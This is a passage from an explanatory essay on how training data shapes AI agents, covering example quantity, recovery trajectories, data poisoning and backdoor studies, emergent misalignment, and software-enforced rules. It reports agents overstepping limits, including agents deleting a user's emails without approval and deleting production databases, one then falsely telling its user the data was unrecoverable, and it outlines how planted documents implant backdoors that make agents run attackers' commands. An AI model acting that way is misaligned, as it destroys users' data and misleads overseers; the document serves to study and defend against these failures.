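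The same model therefore gained 1.6 points in a language it handled well and 18.5 points in one it handled poorly. To predict whether new examples will help, a developer should first check how much relevant material the model has already been trained on.

### More examples or better ones

A small model may benefit more from quantity. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) reports 16 fine-tuning experiments on a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The data came from a collection of 67,074 trajectories, of which 32,161 solved their task. Han scored the successful trajectories for quality, giving higher scores to those in which the agent avoided repeating errors, took few steps, varied its actions and used what its tools returned.

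Han measured how well each model predicted runs it hadn't seen, using the average loss per token:

loss = −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens the original agent wrote, and pᵢ is the probability the new model gives to the i-th of them. After training on 500 random runs, the loss was 0.474, meaning the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 62%. With 1,000 runs, the loss fell to 0.414 and the typical probability rose to about 66%.

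Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 examples cut the loss by nearly 13%. Choosing the 500 highest-scoring runs instead of 500 random ones cut it by only 0.7%, which could be chance. With 2,000 examples, selection cut the loss by 3.6%.

The 3.6% benefit applies only to test runs in the top tenth by the same quality score. On randomly chosen test runs, selection made practically no difference. On the lowest-scoring runs, which were messier than those the model trained on, it increased the loss by about 2%.

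A lower loss also doesn't guarantee that the model would solve more tasks, as the path-finding experiment by Chen and colleagues showed. Han used the loss because models of this size solve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, so detecting a one-percentage-point improvement would take more than 3,000 tasks for each version of the model.

Keeping only solved runs didn't help in Han's experiments, perhaps partly because solved runs come mostly from easy tasks. *SWE-Master* (2026) had two teacher models attempt each software issue between 3 and 12 times. Most of the solved runs took only 20 to 60 turns, which suggests that the issues were fairly simple. If a teacher makes equal numbers of attempts at easy and hard tasks, and succeeds in 90% of the easy attempts and 10% of the hard ones, nine in ten of its solved runs will be on easy tasks. Keeping only solved runs can therefore make a dataset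 less relevant to the hard tasks, where the agent most needs help.

### Demonstrations on longer problems

Developers can also put examples in an agent's context. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) tested this with an artificial problem in which an agent manages a store of energy. At each step, the agent can charge the store at a small cost, or work, which earns more when the store is full but tends to drain it. Versions of the problem differ in how likely each action is to change the energy level.

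The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on optimal solutions to as many as 3,200 of these problems. They then gave it new problems with two demonstrations in the prompt, showing either optimal or random choices. On five-step problems, the model earned 3% to 5% less than the maximum with optimal demonstrations and about 20% less with random ones. On problems of 10 and 15 steps, the shortfalls were about 15% and 20%.

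The advantage of good demonstrations shrank on longer problems because the model did worse with them, while its results with random demonstrations stayed about as bad. Random demonstrations still have some value because they show how the energy level responds to each action. An agent that acted at random fell 46% to 58% short of the maximum.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, helped most on the longer problems. On 15-step problems, increasing the training set from 100 to 3,200 problems cut the shortfall from about 30% to 15%. A model that saw two optimal demonstrations but had no fine-tuning fell 43% short, hardly better than acting at random. Good examples in the prompt are therefore a poor substitute for relevant training, at least for a small model on longer problems.

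### Why the experiments disagree

A few examples work best when a model can already perform most of the steps and only has to learn to combine them. GLM-4.5 could already write code and call tools, whereas Han's model could solve almost none of the benchmark tasks. With the same 78 examples, GLM-4.5 gained 28 points on AgencyBench and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air gained 17. But more capable models don't always gain more, since the smallest model gained the most in Huawei's Python test.

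A plausible explanation is that a few examples can only bring out ability that a model has but doesn't yet use. A very weak model has little ability to bring out, and a model that already does the task well is already using most of what it has.

The choice of measure can also reverse a result. *LIMIT* (2023), an earlier study of chatbots, found that training on 1,000 carefully written examples produced better answers than training on larger datasets when GPT-4 judged the answers, but worse results on standard tests of knowledge. Adding 1,000 examples that resembled those tests improved the model on both measures. A small dataset can thus be enough for one purpose but not for another, and its developer will find the gaps only by testing for them.

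### Examples of recovery

Flawless examples contain no mistakes, so they cannot show an agent how to recover from one. DAgger fills this gap by having an expert label the situations a learner gets into. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) describes recovery trajectories as ones that show how to recognise a failed state, revise the plan and complete the task.

Examples of recovering from mistakes can improve an agent more than additional examples of flawless work. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 30% of its runs and recovers from a fifth of those mistakes, so it succeeds 76% of the time. If more flawless examples halve the number of mistakes, it will succeed 88% of the time. If recovery examples instead raise its recovery rate to four-fifths, it will succeed 94% of the time.

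Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, applied this idea to small agents that analyse satellite images. They argue that small models trained only on perfect runs cope badly when a tool fails, and often repeat the same call or get stuck in a loop. The researchers drew hints from failed runs and used these hints to generate new runs in which the agent made mistakes but eventually succeeded.

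Imitating the whole of such a run would teach the mistakes as well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore leave the wrong turns out of the training loss, which one can write as:

loss = −Σₜ mₜ · ln p(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at turn t, hₜ is everything that came before it, and mₜ is 0 for a wrong action and 1 for any other. Suppose a support agent looks up order 1524, gets an error, rereads the message and then looks up order 1542. Training raises the probability only of rereading the message and making the correct lookup. The wrong lookup and the error stay in the history, so the model learns how to respond to the error.

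With this training, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 65.9% on a benchmark of satellite-image tasks, compared with 43.8% for a model eight times its size that didn't have this training and 71.6% for GPT-5. Recovery examples can explain only part of this result, because the researchers also added reinforcement learning and let the agent write its actions as code, which kept its context shorter.

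Other developers look for the points where runs go wrong. For *Motif 3* (2026), a preliminary model identified decisions in failed runs that were likely to cause failure. The developers then obtained corrected continuations from those points and trained the final model on them, together with complete trajectories. As in DAgger, the corrected continuations begin in situations that a learner actually reached. But the final model starts again from the pretrained version, so some of its mistakes may differ from the ones these continuations correct.

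The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for phone agents that treats failed runs differently depending on the cause. If the right action at a faulty step is clear, the system corrects that step. If the agent began well but the request was too ambitious, the system shortens the request to match what the agent achieved. For example, a failed attempt to find a restaurant and book a table could become a correct example of finding a restaurant, though it would teach the agent nothing about booking. When the same error recurs across many runs, the system creates new tasks that let the agent practise the missing skill through reinforcement learning.

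Han found that choosing runs with few repeated errors worked nearly as well as using the full quality score. This is compatible with the case for recovery examples, because Han counted cases in which an agent met an error and then tried something similar, which often means that it failed to learn from the error. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) lists more useful responses, such as fixing the problem that an error message identifies or testing a hypothesis about its cause. A developer can discard runs that repeat the same failed command and still keep runs that show these responses.

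### Producing trajectories by the hundred thousand

AI companies that build general-purpose agents use far more examples than Xiao and colleagues did. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model with 550 billion parameters, describes how the company trained the model to use a terminal. NVIDIA adapted tasks from existing mathematics and coding data and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write tasks for situations that existing benchmarks covered poorly. DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted the tasks in a live terminal, where it received the real output of its commands, and this produced about 370,000 conversations.

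For software repair, NVIDIA had two other models work on real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It filtered the resulting runs to remove bad habits as well as failures. The filter checks whether a run ends with a valid submission and whether the agent used forbidden version-control commands, such as those that download code from elsewhere. It also checks for agents that alternate endlessly between editing and testing, or that spend most of their turns reading files and rarely edit anything. Some of these runs complete the task, but a model trained to imitate them would learn the same bad habits.

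Generating usable examples involves a lot of waste. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how NVIDIA made search examples for an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super. The company made 24,000 riddles from 50,000 chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database. An agent then tried to solve the riddles by searching the web, which yielded about 7,000 valid trajectories, or 14% of the number of chains. These trajectories averaged about 12 tool calls.

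NVIDIA reused search trajectories from Nemotron 3 Super for the Ultra model and added some from a public dataset. That dataset contained over 97,000 trajectories, but NVIDIA kept only about 21,700 because the sources of the rest weren't cleared for commercial use. Copyright can therefore keep even good examples out of an agent's training data.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an even larger collection, with over a million trajectories and 30 million tool calls. The trajectories come from more than ten harnesses, because examples from a single harness transfer poorly to others. Even an example of a correct bug fix can be less relevant to an agent that has different tools or writes its calls in a different format. The developers also removed runs in which the agent had found the solution online or in the project's history. They trained the model only on what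 the agent wrote, because also training it to predict the tools' responses made later results worse.

These collections are consistent with the success of 78 examples because GLM-4.5's developers had already trained it for coding and agent tasks. Xiao and colleagues were adapting an existing agent to a particular kind of work. A company that wants one model to handle many kinds of work in many harnesses needs examples that cover all of those kinds of work and harnesses.

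### Leaving relevant examples out

Removing relevant data should make an agent worse, and developers sometimes want this. The Chinese company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model amid growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot released the model in its own apps in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights for anyone to download by 4 November.

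Moonshot left material related to cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The failure rate was twice as high without the material, at 19% compared with 9.5%.

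But the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 by leaving the material out, probably because much of what a hacker needs to know is also useful for ordinary programming. A model that has learned to read unfamiliar code, run it and find its bugs has learned most of what it needs to exploit a flaw, even if none of its examples mention an attack.

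The effect may also be easy to reverse. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, including on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. Nobody has shown how many examples a reversal would take, but in Huawei's ArkTS experiment, fewer than a thousand trajectories greatly improved a poorly covered skill.

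## What false or harmful training examples do to an agent

A small share of bad training examples can leave an agent almost unharmed or let an attacker control it, depending largely on whether something in the context distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones. If nothing does, an agent that imitates the examples repeats a mistake about as often as the mistake appears in them.

Suppose instead that 1% of a support agent's training transcripts end in an unwarranted refund, and that all these bad transcripts mention a certain product code, which appears in only 0.1% of the good ones. If ε is the share of bad examples and c is the code, then:

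P(bad | c) = ε · P(c | bad) / (ε · P(c | bad) + (1 − ε) · P(c | good))

With ε = 1%, the result is 91%. The agent will issue an unwarranted refund in about nine out of ten conversations that mention the code and almost never in the rest, so a tester who doesn't know about the code will probably miss the fault.

### Planted documents

Attackers can create such a fault on purpose by planting text where developers collect training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the context. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch to study how many planted documents a backdoor requires. Their backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger.

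The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 on the largest.

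Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A similar backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to get into the context.

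| Model size | Attack success, ordinary trigger | Attack success, rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An attack counts as successful here if the agent wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 tries, so a score of 92.7% could come from a success rate of about 8% per try. Even that rate is serious, because an attacker may need only one success among many users. Without the trigger, the agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

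The attack was much weaker with only 2,500 planted documents, or 0.0005% of the data. The rare trigger then worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run of the largest model. The 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish are therefore a poor guide to how many an attacker would need for a harmful action. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether the number needed for an action stays constant as the training data grows.

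Agents can learn a backdoor from a small number of malicious examples during fine-tuning. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes agents fine-tuned on data that included malicious trajectories. For customer-service agents, 40 malicious examples had no effect, 80 gave the attack a 1% success rate, and 100, or 2.5% of the data, gave it a 97% success rate. For web agents, 454 examples, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 99.1%. The agents still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a company that monitored only task success would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

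### From insecure code to bad advice

Bad examples can also affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported an experiment showing this in 2025 and expanded on it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In one answer, the fine-tuned model told a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

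The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The 20% figure probably overstates how common it is, because they had picked the eight questions for showing interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, training on the same code had no similar effect. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. An assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code is likely to be malicious or careless in other ways, so training on its answers may make malicious text in general more probable.

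Later work offers some support for this explanation. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, cites a finding that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment confined to one subject, and that models learn it more easily. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined the internals of models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. Of the five attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) most closely linked to misalignment, three were in the same place in every model.

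The effect is much less consistent than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. Those two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced the effect but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data.

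A single misalignment rate is also of little use for predicting what a model will do. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

### Harmful actions in an agent's examples

Most of this evidence comes from asking models questions. Dixit instead took an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned it on about 1,000 synthetic trajectories in which an agent sometimes did harm while completing a task. In one, an agent preparing a report on student work slowed down another service's program. Dixit then tested the trained agent 1,000 times in a simulated situation where it could leak confidential information.

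| Training trajectories | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Something else in the trajectories must have affected the agent, perhaps the choice of tools or the order of the calls, but the experiment doesn't identify it. A developer who finds a malicious step in a trajectory may therefore be safer discarding the whole run. Ouyang and colleagues got good results by leaving wrong steps out of the training loss, but those steps were honest mistakes by an agent trying to do the task.

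Malicious intent explains only part of the increase, because harmless trajectories written by the same model, Gemini, produced more than half of it. The effect may also be limited to certain situations. The leak test used a single prompt, and the trained agents never schemed in a separate set of tests.

### Junk text

Poor data can harm a model even when nobody intends it to. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four small models on posts from Twitter/X. They compared junk, defined as short, popular posts, with long posts that nobody had liked or shared. Each dataset had about 1.2 million tokens. The table shows how well Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered school science questions after writing out its reasoning, and how well it found information in long texts.

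| Share of junk | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

In most of its wrong answers to the science questions, the model skipped some or all of its reasoning. An agent with this habit would be more likely to act before checking.

Training on popular posts instead of unpopular ones, whatever their length, lowered the science score by 16.6 points. Xing and colleagues use this result to answer the criticism that their study only confirms "garbage in, garbage out", since popularity isn't a measure of quality. Their defence is reasonable, but "brain rot" is a dramatic name for what may partly be imitation. Posts of under 30 tokens have no room for step-by-step reasoning, so we would expect a model trained on them to give short answers.

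The damage also depends on how one defines junk. In a second version of the experiment, another model sorted the posts by quality. Llama scored 77.6 on the science questions with 80% junk and 76.6 with none. On a test of whether it would follow harmful instructions, its risk score rose from 61.4 to 83.8 after training on good posts and to 84.4 after training on junk, so nearly all of the increase came from training on posts of either kind. Pretraining data is also far more varied than a set of tweets, and a 20% share of junk did little harm in either version.

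### Noise that models tolerate

Models can perform well even after training on large amounts of meaningless text. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) found that a small GPT-2 model still predicted clean text well after training on data with a high error rate. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes adding documents with shuffled words until only about 10% of the collection was untouched. With enough training, larger models did better with the shuffled documents than without them. They were also robust to documents made of random strings.

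A plausible reason is that gibberish is easy to recognise from its context. A model can learn that gibberish follows gibberish without changing what it predicts after a normal sentence. A transcript in which staff politely refund the wrong order looks just like a good one, so the model can't learn to treat it separately. These experiments measured how well models predict text, so they give little reassurance about an agent trained on believable mistakes. Even for pretraining, *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes tolerance of noise as largely unexplored.

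### Labelling bad examples

If a model can discount bad examples it recognises, developers can help by labelling them. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain an unwarranted refund, and the developer adds the instruction "issue a refund without checking" to 950 of those 1,000. Only 50 of the remaining 99,050 transcripts are then bad, so an agent that never receives this instruction should make the mistake about 0.05% of the time instead of 1%.

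This resembles the version of Betley's experiment in which the user asked for insecure code. Researchers have developed this approach into a method called inoculation prompting, which reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein. But the label can act like a backdoor's trigger, and they note that targeted prompts can bring back much of the bad behaviour. Developers also have to find the bad examples before they can label them.

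### Repairing a trained model

Stopping fine-tuning early can prevent some emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, seven training runs on open models produced emergent misalignment. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before its answers to other questions became measurably worse. Betley and colleagues, who studied a different model, had doubted that early stopping would work. Even when it does, the model has still learned to write insecure code, because that was the training task in these experiments.

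Evidence on removing backdoors is mixed. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack on agents, which remained almost as successful after further fine-tuning on clean data. This is to be expected if the clean data never contains the trigger, because the agent is then never trained to respond to it properly.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) had more success with a less direct method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They assumed that the defender doesn't know the original trigger. The defender instead installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to ignore that trigger. In 115 experiments on a tool-calling agent with 8 billion parameters, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the training that followed removed nearly all the rest.

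Traces of the original trigger remained in the model even after it behaved normally. The method also worked less well when an attacker had installed several backdoors at once. Huang and colleagues tested only one small model.

General damage may be harder to undo. Xing and colleagues trained the all-junk model on 50,000 examples of good answers, about 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but its science score was still 17.3 points below the original model's. Repairs can also look more effective than they are. Rao and colleagues found that a seemingly rapid recovery from emergent misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

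### Finding the source of a wrong action

Developers would need fewer repairs if they could remove bad examples before training, but nobody can read a whole pretraining collection. The largest model in the gibberish experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to read them, and leading models train on far more.

Automated filters can search a collection of 260 billion tokens, but they make mistakes. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, the collection has 260 million of them. A filter that wrongly flags one good document in 1,000 would flag about 260,000 good documents, along with at most 250 planted ones. Discarding everything the filter flags could also remove rare but useful documents.

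Finding the cause after an agent has done something wrong is harder still. In principle, the influence of a training example z on an action a in the situation h is:

influence(z) = ln p(a | h, trained with z) − ln p(a | h, trained without z)

Measuring exactly how each training example affects a model's output would require retraining the model without each example in turn. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, approximate this. They train the finished model slightly towards its own output and slightly away from it, then check which training examples' probabilities change the most. Their method outperformed earlier ones, but they call the general question "a fundamental open problem".

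A text can also resemble an answer without being its source. *DataDignity* (2026) tests for this with models given extra pretraining on invented encyclopedia articles. Some decoy articles cover the same topic but leave out the facts needed for the answer. When the researchers disguised the questions, their best method ranked the right articles in its top ten an average of 13.2 percentage points more often than existing search methods did. This task is easier than tracing an agent's action, because the researchers knew which articles contained the answer and had a limited set to search.

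Many wrong actions may have no single source. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 planted documents and also with 500. Removing any one of the 500 would make almost no difference, so each would have an influence close to zero, even though together they caused the behaviour. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong refund, could come from thousands of transcripts that each make it slightly more probable.

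*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge tracing methods by whether they lead to better decisions about training data. This aim is more modest than explaining one action, and probably more realistic. In the backdoor experiments, Hu and colleagues could be confident of the cause because they had planted the documents themselves and the models they trained without those documents never wrote the harmful command.

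## What fixed rules can and cannot guarantee

Cleaner data and retraining make a harmful action less probable, but neither can rule it out. A fixed rule, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, can stop the action no matter how probable it is. Software can enforce rules about the format of a tool call, which calls an agent may make, and the order of its steps. It can do little to enforce a rule about meaning, such as "refunds must be fair".

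### Why an instruction is not a rule

When a developer writes "never issue a refund without checking the order" in the prompt, the instruction becomes part of the context the model uses to compute its scores. It can make the forbidden action much less probable, but softmax never gives an action a probability of zero. In the earlier support agent example, a refund had a score of 0 and a probability of 1.6%. If the instruction lowers that score by 5 points, the probability falls to 0.011%, or about one in 9,200.

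An instruction affects an agent only while it is in the agent's context. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent began deleting emails without waiting, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). It had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and her instruction apparently dropped out when the system condensed the mail to fit the context. Messages telling the agent to stop didn't work, so she had to run to the computer.

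An instruction can fail even when the user has stated it clearly and recently. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit during a freeze on all code changes. He had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

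The agent also wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model generated that explanation the same way it generated the false statement about recovery.

The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still send commands to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent connected only to a development copy can't delete the live data, whatever command it writes.

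A similar deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

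The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed systemic failures at two vendors. His complaint about Railway is understandable, because the agent's mistake would have done the company much less harm if the call that deleted the database could not also have reached the backups.

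### How well instructions work

Incidents show that instructions can fail, but not how often. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they fail in 286 simulated tasks based on 44 real cases. In one task, the user lets an agent consult a programming forum, but the agent can also post there from the user's account. The researchers did not block such unauthorised actions, so only the agent's own choices kept it within the user's instructions.

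Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). The rate in everyday use may be much lower, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents are prone to overstep.

Clear instructions do help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 76 tasks, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. Across three models, the agent overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs when the prompt stated this and 15.8% to 21.1% when it didn't.

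Even the best of these results does not guarantee that a model will never overstep. One model never overstepped in its 76 runs with the statement, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8%. For the same model, the statement's benefit shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied other features of the tasks, such as prompt style and the number of distractions.

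Software can enforce a rule only if it can detect when an action breaks the rule. The table shows what the software needs for four kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the software needs | Can software decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The refund amount must be a number | The text of the call | Yes |
| Permission | The agent may not delete customer records | The call and a list of permitted actions | Yes, if it sees every route to the action |
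| Order | No refund before an identity check | The call and a record of earlier steps | Yes, if the record is accurate |
| Meaning | Refunds must be fair | All the relevant facts and a standard of fairness | Only in part |

### Format

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the software first turns a description of the format, called a schema, into a set of states. Each state records which part of the format the text has reached. For each state, the software lists in advance the tokens that would keep the text valid. Then, at each step of generation, it blocks every token that isn't on the current state's list, and the model chooses from those that remain.

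If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, its new probability is:

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is valid, and 0 if it is not

Suppose a refund tool requires the amount as a number. The model gives 75% to a quotation mark, which would turn the amount into text, 20% to the token "25" and 5% to the token "20". Blocking the quotation mark leaves the valid tokens with a total probability, Z, of 25%. Dividing by Z raises "25" to 80% and "20" to 20%. The quotation mark now has a probability of exactly zero, which no instruction could achieve.

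Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested two constrained-decoding tools, Outlines and XGrammar, on five small models across 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt or writing a tool call. Both tools raised the share of validly formatted outputs to 100% for every model. Content errors became rarer but didn't disappear.

| Model | Valid format, no constraint | Content score, no constraint | Content score, XGrammar |
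|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 92.9% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 78.6% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The constraint fixed cases where a model gave the right value in the wrong form, such as a price as text instead of a number. It couldn't supply a missing step. One task required a web search and an email, and the smallest model wrote only the search, with or without the constraint. The constraint didn't prevent this because the format accepted a single call. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

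The tools differ in speed. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a format and slowed most of the models by less than 4%. Outlines took an average of 2 to 5 seconds, depending on the model, and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%. The benchmark has only 14 tasks, so it gives a rough idea of how much constraints help. Larger models also have less trouble with formats even without constraints.

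### How a format can change the choice

Blocking invalid tokens one at a time can change which valid output the model chooses. Suppose a support agent begins a tool call with "refund" 90% of the time and with "escalate", which is already a complete and valid call, 10% of the time. After "refund", it continues with "and_close" 99% of the time, but no tool has that name. The only valid continuation is "partial", at 1%. Without blocking, the agent produces "escalate" 10% of the time and "refund" followed by "partial" 0.9% of the time. Blocking "and_close" raises the second figure to 90%, so the less likely of the two valid calls becomes the more likely one.

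Both opening words can lead to a valid call, so the software blocks neither, and the agent still starts with "refund" 90% of the time. At the next step, the software blocks "and_close", which leaves only "partial". The agent therefore issues a partial refund 90% of the time, although the model originally gave that action a probability of only 0.9%.

If the software instead let the model write complete calls and discarded the invalid ones, escalation would make up about 92% of the valid calls, since 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92.

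| Call | No constraint | Blocking token by token | Discarding invalid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund and close (no such tool) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Partial refund | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| Escalate | 10% | 10% | 92% |

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that constrained decoding multiplies the probability of each valid output by 1 / (α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ), where αₜ is the total probability of the valid tokens at step t. For the partial refund, α is 1 at the first step and 0.01 at the second, so its probability rises a hundredfold. For escalation, α is 1 throughout, so its probability stays the same. The distortion is therefore small unless the software often has to force the model to follow the format.

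Discarding invalid calls avoids the distortion but takes about nine attempts per valid call in this example. Reddy and colleagues propose a remedy that needs less computation, in which the model writes an unconstrained draft and then uses it as a guide when writing the constrained version.

Constraints can seriously hurt a model that already does well without them. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of data formats, a 405-billion-parameter model got 92.5% of outputs right on the first try when it was only asked to use the format. When the format was enforced, it got 35.0% right on the first try, although it reached 100% after it could repair its errors. The paper suggests that the constraint pushed the model onto improbable paths. This explanation fits the theory, but the benchmark didn't test it separately.

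*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a model writes each field's name before its value, so the name influences the value. A support agent might fill in a field called "reason_for_refusal" differently from one called "reason", though both accept any text.

### Permission

A format can restrict an agent to a fixed list of tools, but whether a call is allowed often depends on facts outside the call. A rule checker can look these facts up. It receives each tool call after the model has written it and before the software executes it, compares the call with its rules, and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. A rule for refunds could look like this:

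`allow refund if order.customer = caller and amount <= order.total`

Suppose the model tries to refund another customer's order. The checker looks up the order, finds that the customers don't match, and blocks the call. The harness can return the reason to the model as an error message. The checker doesn't change the model, so the agent may try again, but the checker will block the call each time. Zhang and colleagues cite systems of this kind, including Progent (2025), which lets developers program limits on an agent's tools.

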